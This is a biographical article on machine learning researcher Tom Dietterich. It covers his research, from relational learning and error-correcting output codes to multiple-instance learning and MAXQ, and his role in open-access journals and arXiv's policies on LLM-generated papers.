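# Tom Dietterich: his career in machine learning, from Stanford to Oregon State and arXiv

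## How did Tom Dietterich come to machine learning, and what was the field like then?

Thomas G. Dietterich (born 1954) is an American computer scientist and Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Oregon State University. His field is machine learning, in which researchers build programs that improve from data or experience instead of following rules written by hand. When he entered the field in 1977, a graduate student could still read almost everything its researchers had written. He later contributed several of its methods, edited its first journal, led two scientific societies and chaired the computer science section of arXiv, the free server where most machine learning papers first appear. Oregon State University counts him among the field's founders in its official biography, *Thomas G. Dietterich*.

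### From Kuhn to Michalski

Dietterich learned to program in Basic in his early teens; he had an uncle who worked on General Electric's time-sharing system. He learned Fortran in high school and tried to build an adding machine out of logic chips. But he told Marion Neumann in *AI Profiles* (2019) that he did not really know what computer science was until graduate school.

Dietterich studied mathematics at Oberlin College in Ohio, graduating in 1977 with honors in probability and statistics. Machine learning researchers at the time made almost no use of either. He became interested in learning programs through a class in political philosophy, as he told Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who interviews pioneers of the field in the 2026 podcast series *Machine Learning*. The professor had the science and engineering students read Karl Marx, who claimed to be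 a scientist, alongside Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and asked them whether Marx was one. Kuhn argued that scientists work inside a shared framework, or paradigm, until the problems they cannot solve within it pile up and they move to another. Dietterich came away wondering how people could get from a common-sense idea of physics to quantum mechanics by a series of rational steps. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, held that discovery had to be some kind of ordinary problem solving, which would mean that a program could do it too.

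Dietterich calls his entry into the field partly accidental. In the fall of 1977 he started at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and took an assistantship with Ryszard Michalski, who was writing programs that learned descriptions from examples. Dietterich admits that this was far from mechanising science, but he saw enough of a connection to stay with it.

### Michalski's learning problem

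Michalski gave his programs positive and negative examples of a concept and wanted a description that separated them. This is supervised learning, which means learning to predict a label from examples that come with their correct labels. In the simplest version, each example is a fixed list of measurements, called a feature vector. Michalski's examples had parts, and the relations between the parts mattered, as they do in a chemical molecule. He used toy trains as an illustration, some heading east and some west, each a string of cars with different contents. The trains are still available to researchers as Michalski and Stepp's *INDUCE Trains Data set* (1994), which closely resembles data that Michalski and a colleague described in 1977.

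One can draw such an example as a graph, with a labelled point for each car or load and a line for each relation between them. The program looks for the smallest piece of graph that occurs in every positive example and in no negative one. If every eastbound train had a short closed car and no westbound train did, the answer would be a single point marked "short, closed". Often no single piece meets this condition, so the program looks for a set of pieces such that every positive example contains at least one of them and no negative example contains any.

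The difficulty is the amount of computation. To find out whether a candidate piece occurs in an example, the program has to try to match the points of one with the points of the other (the subgraph isomorphism problem). Checking a single candidate with four points against a single example with twenty can mean trying up to 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 matches. Much of the research went into reducing the number of these checks.

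Dietterich and Michalski (1979), in *Learning and Generalization of Characteristic Descriptions*, proposed criteria for judging methods of this kind. They applied them to published methods by Bruce Buchanan's group at Stanford, by Hayes-Roth and by Vere, and to one of their own. The comparison appeared in the proceedings of that August's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Tokyo. Dietterich had worked through the algorithms by hand, counting the graph matchings each one needed. He remembers it as the first attempt to compare several learning algorithms on more or less the same task, though that is hard to check. The number of matchings measures effort, but not how often a learned description would be right on a new example.

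### Stanford and the knowledge engineers

While working on the master's degree he received in 1979, Dietterich came across DENDRAL, a Stanford project on programs that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He moved to Stanford for his doctorate under Buchanan and inherited some of the code that Mitchell had written there as a student. Buchanan suited him well. Buchanan's PhD was in philosophy, and Mitchell credits him with the first program to discover new symbolic knowledge that a scientific journal could publish.

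Most people around them worked instead on knowledge-based systems, programs that reason with rules taken from human experts. This was the leading approach to AI around 1980, and the focus of Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, which Edward Feigenbaum ran. A researcher would interview a specialist and write down what the specialist knew as if-then rules, which the program then chained together by logic. Ted Shortliffe's MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood this way. Because medical evidence is seldom conclusive, Shortliffe also had to attach "certainty factors" to the reasoning.

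Feigenbaum had little interest in learning. He thought the problem should be framed as knowledge acquisition, meaning getting knowledge into the computer, and Dietterich recalls being "kind of lonely" as a result. Feigenbaum's view was reasonable at the time, because interviews with experts had produced programs that worked on real medical problems, while Dietterich says nearly everyone in machine learning outside the Stanford group was working on toy problems.

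Dietterich names Michael Genesereth as a strong influence. Genesereth had about half a dozen students looking for more sophisticated kinds of reasoning than the logic programming language Prolog offered. Some of Dietterich's fellow students, including Eric Horvitz, took classes in the engineering-economic systems department and brought back ways to reason with probabilities.

### A program that studies Unix

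Buchanan gave his students a lot of freedom, so Dietterich returned to automated science. He needed a setting realistic enough to be interesting but simple enough for a thesis, and he chose the command shell of the Unix operating system. An artificial scientist would type commands that list, copy and move files or change their protections, then use the output to work out what was happening inside the system. Its theory of each command would be a small computer program.

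Learning was hard because most of what matters in a file system is hidden. Suppose the learner successfully copies one file onto another, then tries the same command the next day and gets an error because somebody has write-protected the second file. To make sense of the error, the learner has to know about the protection, which it can only discover through other commands, such as "ls", which lists files, and "cat", which prints their contents. But it is still forming a theory of what those commands do, and it needs to know the hidden state to do that.

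Researchers would now describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts on a world it observes only indirectly. Dietterich points out that people who work on such problems usually assume they already know what the actions do. His learner did not start with that knowledge, and the hidden state included every file on the machine, with its contents and protections.

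Dietterich (1984), in *Learning About Systems That Contain State Variables*, proposed the iterative extension method for learning about such systems. The learner begins with a partial theory and uses it to interpret some of the system's behaviour, which constrains what the hidden variables could be. The learner extends its theory to fit these constraints, adding new hidden variables if necessary, then uses the improved theory to interpret more complicated behaviour. It repeats this process until the theory covers the whole system.

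He also gave demanding conditions under which the method would succeed. The learner must be able to observe the state information, break it into parts, and learn each individual change of state. These conditions assume away much of what made Unix hard. The learner in the paper was also meant to watch a tutorial session, presumably with the lessons in a helpful order, which is easier than designing its own experiments.

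The thesis he finished that year, *Constraint-Propagation Techniques for Theory-Driven Data Interpretation*, was narrower still. It dealt with state estimation, which meant using a theory of the commands to infer the hidden state from their output. One question was whether a program with a buggy version of "ls" could notice the bug and try to fix it. Dietterich says he did not solve the original problem. When Mitchell suggested that a program would now start by reading the documentation, Dietterich agreed that this would help, but said that God had not provided documentation for the earth.

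### Thirty people and a hundred papers

In 1980, between the Tokyo paper and the thesis, Dietterich attended the first machine learning workshop, at Carnegie Mellon. Michalski, Mitchell and Jaime Carbonell organised it, and Dietterich credits them with launching the field in an interview with Richard Bright in *AI and Machine Learning*. By that account, it is generous to call Dietterich himself a founder, since he was there as a student to present a comparison of algorithms.

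He remembers about thirty people in the room and about thirty different talks. Mitchell spoke on LEX, a program that learned to solve integrals, and Dietterich recalls the psychologist John Anderson speaking on models of human cognition. Dietterich thought the most interesting talk was Ross Quinlan's, on a program called ID3. Quinlan had enormous tables of chess endgame positions, and ID3 reduced them to a decision tree, a sequence of questions used to classify a position.

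Quinlan's ID3 surprised his audience by looking at all the data at once. Mitchell says it had not occurred to him that a program could do this. He and many others had written programs that took one example, revised their hypothesis and waited for the next. Dietterich thinks this habit came partly from earlier learning programs and partly from chemistry, where measurements were so expensive that data arrived one example at a time. ID3 also surprised the audience by using plain feature vectors, because most of them believed that serious learning needed logic with relations, like Michalski's graphs.

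Dietterich soon surveyed the field for a *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* that Feigenbaum was planning. Graduate students were to write the chapters, and Dietterich took on "Learning and Inductive Inference". He read what he believed was the entire literature, perhaps a hundred papers. He recalls that about ten pages of the chapter covered perceptrons (early neural networks) and control theory, and 178 covered everything else.

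The figure of a hundred papers reflects Dietterich's position in the field as much as the field's size, since statisticians and engineers had been working on the same problem for years under other names. Richard Duda and Peter Hart had published a textbook on classifying data in 1973, but in Dietterich's experience nobody at Stanford taught from it. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who became two of the best-known statisticians in machine learning, were doctoral students in a department about a hundred metres away, but they and Dietterich never met. He doubts that meeting would have helped, because none of them would have realised they were working on the same thing.

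### One right answer, or a good enough one

The two groups differed most in how they defined success. Dietterich and his colleagues believed that a learning problem had one right answer, a statement in logic that the program either found or did not. They had inherited this view from John McCarthy's programme for AI, in which everything a computer knows is such a statement. When Dietterich ran Michalski's algorithms, they often returned an expression that fitted the training examples just as well as the one he had in mind, and he counted that as a failure.

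Someone who thinks this way has little reason to use a test set, which is a set of examples the researcher holds back from training to estimate how often a learned program is right. Dietterich says the field had no settled notion of a test set. Quinlan first presented even ID3 as a way to reproduce its chess tables exactly, which Dietterich regards as compression rather than inductive learning.

The alternative came from Leslie Valiant, a theorist who published "A Theory of the Learnable" in 1984. Mitchell invited him to speak at the third machine learning workshop. Valiant asked for a learner that is "probably approximately correct". Such a learner is given a tolerable error rate ε, a tolerable chance of failure δ, and training examples drawn at random from a fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the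 same source. The data and computing time it needs must also grow only polynomially, so that harder problems do not quickly become impractical.

A simple case shows why modest amounts of data can be enough. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them is correct, and the learner picks any rule that fits all m training examples. A bad rule, one with an error rate above ε, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule at all survives is therefore at most N × e^(−εm), and this drops to δ or less once

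m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With ε and δ both at 10%, 162 examples are enough for a million candidate rules, and 231 are enough for a billion. The learner only has to find a rule that agrees with the correct one most of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if the new examples come from a different source than the old ones.

Dietterich found the talk very puzzling at first. He later saw it as permission to stop looking for the one right answer, and he dates statistical machine learning from Valiant's paper. That date fits researchers who, like him, had come to the field through logic. But in the Soviet Union, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already developed a sophisticated statistical theory of learning in the 1960s and 1970s, published in journals that few people in American AI read.

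Not everyone changed course at once. In *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, Dietterich, Nicholas Flann and Wilkins reviewed the 31 papers on learning from the August 1985 conference in Los Angeles. Explanation-based learning was among the most active topics. In this method, which is much closer to Feigenbaum's approach than to Valiant's, a program uses knowledge it already has to explain an example and then generalises from the explanation. Dietterich and Flann wrote their part in Corvallis, Oregon, where Dietterich had joined the faculty of Oregon State University in 1985.

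## What did his research at Oregon State contribute?

At Oregon State, Dietterich stopped looking for the one right answer and began to measure how often a learned program is right on new examples. The change came partly from NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to pronounce written English. Dietterich bought a speech synthesiser and tried decision trees on the same task. He told Mitchell that the trees did slightly worse than the network, but that he realised neural network researchers and his own colleagues were solving the same problem with different tools. He credits Pat Langley and a group at Irvine with pressing the field to use separate test sets.

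### Error-correcting output codes

NETtalk assigns each letter one of 54 phonemes (speech sounds) and one of six stresses. Most neural network methods of the time worked best on questions with only two answers. Researchers usually got around this by training one yes-or-no classifier per class and picking the class whose classifier gave the strongest "yes", so a single bad classifier could make the answer wrong.

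In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and his doctoral student Ghulum Bakiri applied a telecommunications technique to classification. Engineers who send data over a noisy line add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors. Dietterich and Bakiri treated the correct class as the message and the learning process as the noisy line. They gave each class a string of bits, called its codeword, and trained a separate classifier to predict each bit. To classify a new example, the program combines the predicted bits into a string and picks the class with the nearest codeword.

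Their recipe for four classes gives the codewords below. The last column compares each of them with the string 0011011.

| Class | Codeword | Bits that differ from 0011011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111111 | 3 |
| 2 | 0000111 | 3 |
| 3 | 0011001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0101010 | 3 |

The first classifier learns to tell class 1 from the rest, the second to tell classes 1 and 4 from classes 2 and 3, and so on through all seven ways of dividing four classes into two groups. Suppose the seven classifiers output 0011011. No class has that codeword, but class 3's codeword differs from it by only one bit, so the program chooses class 3. If class 3 is the right answer, the program got it right even though the sixth classifier made a mistake.

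Any two of these codewords differ in exactly four places, so the program can correct one wrong bit. Two wrong bits can leave the string halfway between two codewords. In general, if codewords differ in at least d places, the program can correct (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. The one-classifier-per-class scheme is also a code, with codewords 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, but these differ in only two places, so it cannot correct any errors.

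The code helps only if the classifiers make their mistakes on different examples. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore kept the columns of the code different from one another, as well as the rows, because two classifiers that learn nearly the same division will make nearly the same mistakes. They could not explain why classifiers trained by the same algorithm on the same data should make independent errors, and called this the key open problem. Dietterich and another student, Eun Bae Kong, studied this question for decision trees in a companion paper.

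The main comparison used eight data sets and C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. Error-correcting codes did significantly better than a single tree choosing among all the classes on six of the data sets, with no detectable difference on the other two. With neural networks, the codes did significantly better than one classifier per class on three of five data sets. On 1,000 held-out words from the NETtalk dictionary, decision trees with error-correcting codes got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for a single tree, 68.6% for one tree per class, and 66.7% for trees using Sejnowski and Rosenberg's code.

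The gain required much larger trees. For recognising printed letters, a 207-bit code needed trees with 332,383 leaves in total, against 2,353 for the single tree, so nobody could read the result as an explanation. With neural networks and all 16,000 training letters, the gain disappeared, and one classifier per class did very slightly better. On that task the codes helped most when the training set was small. Dietterich and Bakiri took this as a sign that the method works by reducing variance, which is how much the learned program depends on the particular training sample.

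Dietterich and Bakiri traced the idea back to a 1963 report by Richard Duda and two colleagues, so their main contribution was to show how well it worked across many tasks. They also found that it hardly mattered which class got which codeword, since five random assignments on NETtalk all scored between 73.3% and 73.8%. Researchers are still studying the method. *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) reexamined whether the assignment matters, and *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (2026) is a more recent study.

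### Combining classifiers and comparing them

An error-correcting code is also like a compact vote, in which a few wrong votes don't change the result. In the 1990s researchers developed many other ways of combining classifiers into what they called ensembles. The classifiers in an ordinary ensemble all predict the same target, whereas each classifier in Dietterich and Bakiri's method predicts a different one.

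Dietterich wrote a review of ensemble methods. He remembers the excitement over one of them, boosting, whose inventors tested it on 26 data sets and found it much better than a single decision tree. Quinlan was suspicious, because a vote among decision trees is equivalent to one gigantic tree, and many of that tree's leaves contain no training data, so it ought to do badly on new examples. Dietterich still considers this a good question and suspects that nobody has fully answered it.

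Luck can also affect such comparisons. One of the eight data sets in the 1995 paper had only 26 test cases, so a single case moved the score by nearly four percentage points. In the late 1990s Dietterich published a paper on statistical tests of whether one classifier is really better than another. He saw it as completing a change in which machine learning researchers were "basically becoming statisticians".

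### Molecules with many shapes

In the early 1990s Dietterich worked part time for three years at Arris Pharmaceutical, a start-up that wanted to use machine learning to design drugs. Most drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule. But a small molecule keeps changing shape as its bonds rotate, and a laboratory test can show that it is active without showing which shape was responsible.

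In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) compared this to a locksmith's problem. Everyone in an office has a key chain with at least one key that opens the supply room. The locksmith gets the whole key chains, may not try the door, and has to work out what shape of key opens it. The molecule is the key chain, and its possible shapes are the keys. A molecule is inactive if none of its shapes binds and active if at least one does, so the label "active" doesn't identify which shape binds.

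They tested their algorithms on synthetic musks, whose smell human judges had rated in published studies. The first data set had 47 musks and 45 similar molecules that were not musks, with 476 shapes in total. The second had 39 musks, 63 non-musks and 6,598 shapes; 72 molecules were in both sets. They described each shape by 166 numbers. Most of these were distances from the centre of the molecule to its surface in fixed directions, and four gave the position of an oxygen atom. Each hypothesis placed upper and lower bounds on some of these numbers, which defined a box in 166-dimensional space. The program predicted that a molecule was a musk if any of its shapes fell inside the box.

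The best algorithm starts from a single point and grows a box until it contains at least one shape of every musk. It then keeps only the measurements that best separate musks from non-musks, and on the first data set it discarded more than 80% of them. Next it chooses again which shape of each musk to count, and it repeats these steps until the choices stop changing. Finally, it widens the box a little, because the tightest box would exclude too many new musks.

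To measure accuracy, they held out a tenth of the molecules at a time and trained on the rest.

| Method | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Box grown around one shape per musk | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Smallest box around every shape of every musk | 80.4% | 72.6% |
| Neural network | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 68.5% | 58.8% |

On the second data set, always answering "not a musk" would have scored 61.8%, slightly more than the decision tree. Ordinary methods have trouble here because wrongly accepting one shape is enough to misclassify a non-musk molecule, and there are about 65 shapes per molecule. If a classifier wrongly accepts 2% of shapes and its errors are independent, it has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^65) of accepting at least one shape out of 65. The decision tree mistook 35 of the 63 non-musks for musks, and the best algorithm mistook two.

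Some of the improvement came from the boxes themselves, since the simple box in the second row also beat the neural network and the decision tree without accounting for multiple shapes. The 92.4% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the algorithm's settings to do well on that same data. They fixed the settings before the second test, so 89.2% is the more reliable figure, though the shared molecules make it somewhat less so.

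Dietterich and colleagues admitted that the method was of limited use for real drugs. It gave only a yes or no, when chemists want to know how strongly a molecule binds. It assumed a single way of binding, and it needed all the molecules lined up in a standard position. But the problem was common outside chemistry. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) used the same set-up to learn a description of a person from a series of images that contained the person somewhere, and applied it to choosing stocks.

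### MAXQ

In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards received over time to learn which actions to take. Dietterich first heard of it at a conference committee meeting, where Rich Sutton, one of its founders, explained it to him and the theorist David Haussler. The explanation left them "completely baffled". He learned it properly when he had to write a review chapter. With a grant from NASA, he then adapted the method behind a successful backgammon program to schedule work on the space shuttle, and he recalls that it beat what NASA was using.

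The standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward to come if the learner takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. In a large problem the table becomes huge, and learning is slow because information about a distant reward has to pass back through every step that led to it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich proposed dividing the task into subtasks, much as a programmer divides a program into subroutines.

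His example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. Each action costs 1 point and a successful delivery earns 20. The whole trip, called Root, consists of Get (fetch the passenger) and Put (deliver the passenger). Both of these use Navigate, which drives the taxi to a marked square. The central equation is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

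Here i is the current subtask, s is the state of the world, and a is the next action, which can itself be a subtask. Q is the total reward expected from subtask i if the taxi starts with a. V is the part of that reward earned while the taxi does a, and C is the part earned afterwards, until i is complete.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of a passenger whose destination is seven moves from the pickup point. For the whole trip, starting with Get:

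- V(Get, s) is −2, for one move and one pickup.
- C(Root, s, Get) is 12, because seven moves and a putdown cost 8 and the delivery earns 20.
- Q(Root, s, Get) is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

The −2 breaks down in the same way, into −1 for Navigate and −1 for completing Get afterwards. Within Navigate, the move north is worth −1 and nothing is left to complete, so C is 0. The whole trip is therefore worth −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

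Dividing up the task doesn't by itself reduce the number of values to store. There are 25 taxi positions, five places the passenger can be (including inside the taxi) and four destinations, which makes 500 states. Q-learning stores a value for each of the six basic actions in each state, or 3,000 values in total. MAXQ would need 14,000 if every subtask used the full state.

But most subtasks depend on only a small part of the state. The best route to a given square is the same whether or not the passenger is on board, and wherever the passenger wants to go, which cuts the values for Navigate from 8,000 to 400. Get always ends at the pickup point, wherever the taxi starts, so the value of finishing the trip depends only on the 16 combinations of pickup point and destination. The total falls to 632. Dietterich worked out five conditions under which it is safe to leave information out, and proved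 that the learning algorithm still converges when they hold.

He tested the method on a harder version, in which a fifth of the taxi's moves went sideways and the passenger sometimes changed destination on the way. MAXQ found the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and Q-learning took roughly twice as long to do as well. Without the shortened tables, MAXQ was slower than Q-learning. Q-learning eventually found a better policy than MAXQ, because the hierarchical taxi was slow to react when the passenger's destination changed. Dietterich fixed this by gradually letting the taxi reconsider its choice of subtask after every move.

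The programmer still has to supply the hierarchy, and Dietterich found it easy to get wrong. In one of his examples, a natural-looking definition of two subtasks would send a robot back and forth between two rooms forever. The robot also learns the best solution to each subtask separately, so it may leave a room by the nearest door when another door is closer to its final goal.

In a July 2024 profile, Oregon State University credits this work with accelerating research on deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks. Dietterich, however, told Mitchell that the framework was "very elegant but not practical".

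### Ecology

Around 2000 Dietterich had what he calls a mid-career crisis. He knew how to publish papers and win grants, but he saw no effect on the real world. Feigenbaum had once advised him to collaborate with the smartest people he could find on campus, and at Oregon State many of them were ecologists. According to Oregon State University's *Tom Dietterich Profile*, he also wanted to have an impact on "something that really mattered", and the Earth's ecosystems were under threat.

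One project, BugID, aimed to build devices that would capture, photograph and sort insects so that scientists could measure the health of forests and streams. Another helped the Cornell Lab of Ornithology model bird migration from sightings that volunteers submit to the eBird website. Volunteers submitted more than 3.1 million observations in March 2012. Dietterich also applied reinforcement learning to managing wildfires and invasive species, where the benefits of a decision can take years to appear.

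Dietterich and Carla Gomes of Cornell University won two large grants from the National Science Foundation and created the Institute for Computational Sustainability. At Oregon State, he helped bring together faculty from seven graduate programmes to teach ecosystem informatics, which combines ecology with mathematics and computer science. He regards the ecological work as a big success and mentions its graduate students in particular.

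### An assistant that learns

His other attempt at practical work began with Personal Assistant that Learns, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in about 2003. It aimed to build software that would manage a person's calendar and documents, help with presentations, and attend meetings and note what people had agreed to do. Dietterich believes DARPA spent more than $100 million on it over five years. SRI International, a research institute, ran most of the work through about 26 subcontracts. Dietterich joined in the second year to manage the 17 that dealt with learning, and says his job was mostly to present their results as a story that would keep the funding coming.

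The assistants saved everything they observed, so they filled the computer's disk in about four days. Scheduling meetings was harder than anyone had expected, because it depends on details such as whom the user must not offend, and perhaps a medical appointment that colleagues should not hear about. Explaining such preferences to an assistant could take longer than doing the task by hand. Large language models can now do many of the things DARPA wanted, but Dietterich expects developers of today's AI agents to face the same problems with privacy, memory and preferences.

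His own research for the programme led to TaskTracer, which organised a Windows computer around the user's projects. Someone who opened a project would find its emails, folders and web pages together, whichever applications had created them. Dietterich and his colleagues turned it into a company, Smart Desktop, and tested beta versions of the product. It failed because they had thought about finding information but had not studied how people did the rest of their work. "We had really beautiful forks", Dietterich says, but users needed the other utensils too. Users also had to keep telling the computer which task they were working on, and the benefit was not worth the trouble.

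A buyer acquired Smart Desktop for its staff. Dietterich writes on his website that the company became part of Decho, a cloud computing business of the storage company EMC, while the university's 2024 profile says that VMware acquired it through Decho.

He co-founded two other companies. Strands, which began as MusicStrands, made recommendation software and was sold in 2020. BigML sells machine learning as a cloud service, and he was still its chief scientist in 2024.

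### Students and retirement

The practical work changed Dietterich's job from teaching classes to writing proposals, funding colleagues and managing their projects. He no longer had time to keep up with the literature as he had in the 1980s and 1990s. He has some regrets about this, but thinks one cannot pursue both impact and "cool little technical things". Oregon State named him a Distinguished Professor, its highest honour for faculty, in 2013. He retired in 2016 and became an emeritus professor, but continued to manage grants until 2023.

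By the university's count, he mentored more than 70 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and three quarters of the postdocs took academic jobs. His former students and staff include Dan Sheldon, who went to the University of Massachusetts, and Rebecca Hutchinson, who became a professor of both computer science and fisheries and wildlife at Oregon State. His last doctoral student was due to graduate in the summer of 2024. He also helped set up the university's AI degrees. Oregon State says it was the first US university to offer both a master's and a doctorate in AI as an interdisciplinary field.

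In July 2024 he was still leading research into the quality of data from the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory's weather stations. One use of his later research on anomaly detection is detecting new kinds of sensor failure in such stations.

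## How has he shaped the way machine learning research is published?

Oregon State University lists Dietterich as executive editor of *Machine Learning*, the field's first journal, from 1992 to 1998. In 2001, he was one of 40 people who resigned from its editorial board in support of a free competing journal.

### A free journal

The competitor was the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which began in 2000 and put each paper online for free as soon as its editors accepted it. The university's biography calls Dietterich a co-founder. JMLR's own history names Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, as the founder, who assembled a founding team and set the journal up as a non-profit. The first announcement, in August 2000, lists Dietterich as one of 17 action editors, who handle individual papers, and one of 19 advisers. Kaelbling initiated the project, but the two accounts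 agree if "co-founder" means an early member of the team.

Kluwer Academic Publishers, a Dutch company, owned *Machine Learning*. After discussions with Kluwer about its fees and restrictions, members of the journal's board began to resign in July 2001. Michael Jordan, a researcher at Berkeley, coordinated a joint letter, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tom Mitchell also signed. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) made the 40 resignations public on 8 October.

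A university paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access to the journal, and an individual paid $120. The signatories accepted that commercial publishing had once served them well, because when the journal started, researchers needed a company to print and distribute their papers. By 2001 they could do this themselves over the Internet, and the fees mainly kept out readers who could not pay. Authors received none of the revenue. In return for their work, they wanted as many people as possible to read it.

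Kluwer Academic Publishers replied eleven days later with *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001). It promised to post papers free on the journal's website as soon as they were accepted, and encouraged authors to put them on their own sites too. It kept the $120 price and planned to charge libraries slightly more in 2002 for a larger journal. It also argued that revenue from journals like *Machine Learning* paid for new ones that might never have started otherwise.

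According to a *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reprints, Kluwer had not let authors post their papers even on personal web pages, but it changed that policy after the mass resignation. The change gave the protesters much of what they had asked for.

The *Globe* also reported doubts about the new journal. Robert Holte, then the editor of *Machine Learning*, supported it but pointed out that it had no track record, which matters to tenure committees. Shai Ben-David, who stayed on the old board, worried that an online journal with no page limit might accept too many papers. Kaelbling replied that the same people were doing the same work. Dietterich told the paper that he was "emotionally attached" to *Machine Learning* and owned every issue, "but things change".

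JMLR soon had its track record. In the citation rankings for 2002 it came first among 74 AI journals. Volunteers still run it.

### The Nature boycott

Dietterich made the same case when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. He and Neil Lawrence, the founding editor of a free series of conference proceedings, drafted a statement whose signatories refused to submit to, review for or edit the new journal. The statement, on an Oregon State University website, quotes the 2001 letter and notes that virtually all the field's major outlets charge neither readers nor authors. JMLR dates the statement to December 2017, but the public dispute took place in spring 2018. Daws (2018) counted 2,366 signatures by 2 May, and Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, cited a figure from the magazine *Science* of about 3,000 by 15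 May.

The new journal's editors replied on Twitter that it could "co-exist" with free journals and arXiv. They saw its role as connecting different fields and publishing interdisciplinary work, according to The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal*. This answer was reasonable for a biologist or an engineer who uses machine learning, but less so for someone whose own field already had free outlets. The journal launched in January 2019 despite the boycott. The boycott's organisers had less leverage than in 2001, when the protesters had been doing the old journal's editorial work themselves.

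### What arXiv's moderators do

The papers on arXiv are preprints, which authors make public before peer review or without it. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded the server in 1991, and it now holds more than three million papers.

An arXiv moderator is a volunteer who checks whether a submission is scholarly and in the right category, without reviewing it in full. A typical day's work is ten papers in about ten minutes, according to arXiv's guide for *Volunteer Moderators*. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Moderators can move a paper to another category or flag one that contains no original research, such as a course project. An author who disagrees can appeal, and most appeals take less than two weeks. The chair of the subject section will look at complaints about procedure but is "highly unlikely" to overrule a moderator on content, according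 to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

A moderator who has only a minute for a paper can't check its proofs or experiments, and has to rely partly on how it reads. For decades this worked fairly well, because someone who could write a fluent technical paper usually had something to report. Large language models (LLMs) made fluency a less reliable sign, and the research institute Data & Society says it can now mask a lack of substance.

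Dietterich has moderated arXiv's machine learning category since 2007, and by 2024 he was chair of the computer science section. In October 2026 he was also chair of the Editorial Advisory Council, whose regular members are the section chairs. UKSG (2023), an association of librarians and publishers, describes the council as arXiv's editorial board, which organises and monitors moderation. The two posts give him a say in policy across arXiv. News reports connect him with three recent policies, but these were arXiv's rather than his own, and he played a different part in each.

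### Reviews and position papers

In October 2025 arXiv announced that it would require proof that computer science review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for an opinion) had already passed peer review. It would probably reject papers submitted without that proof. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv as saying it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". LLMs had made such papers easy to write because the papers need no new results. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement, since it had never promised to take these papers and had accepted only those that moderators found worthwhile.

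arXiv announced this in its own name. Dietterich chaired the section it applied to and presumably had a part in the decision, but how large a part is not public.

The announcement included no measurements, so *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) used two detection methods to estimate how much of the text in arXiv's papers came from LLMs. The share was higher in reviews than in other papers, as arXiv had suggested. But there are far more ordinary research papers than reviews, and the estimated number of LLM-generated research papers was almost six times the number of LLM-generated reviews. The rule therefore doesn't affect most LLM-generated papers. It also affects some categories more than others, and Computers & Society could lose half its papers.

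These results are weaker evidence against the rule as a way to save moderators' time than as a way to keep LLM text off arXiv, because a detector cannot measure whether a paper is worth reading. It might give the same score to a careful survey written with an LLM's help and to a worthless one, and a moderator has to spend time telling them apart. Peer reviewers can judge that better, but a survey can be months out of date by the time they finish.

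### The one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what an LLM had produced. According to 404 Media, his examples were references to papers that do not exist and remarks from the model that the authors had left in, such as an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary and a note that the numbers in a table were only illustrative and should be replaced with the real ones. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

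A false reference may do little harm to a paper's argument, but Dietterich argued that authors who missed it cannot have checked the rest, so "we can't trust anything in the paper". He based the penalty on arXiv's Code of Conduct, which makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them (FlowingData, 2026). Authors may still use LLMs, but arXiv expects them to report any significant use.

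Dietterich wrote that "we" had recently clarified the penalties. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv was enforcing long-standing policies after internal discussions about how to apply them consistently. So the decision was collective, and Dietterich made it public. He probably has more personal control over individual cases, because he is the section chair for computer science. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the evidence moderators find before a ban takes effect, and that authors can appeal.

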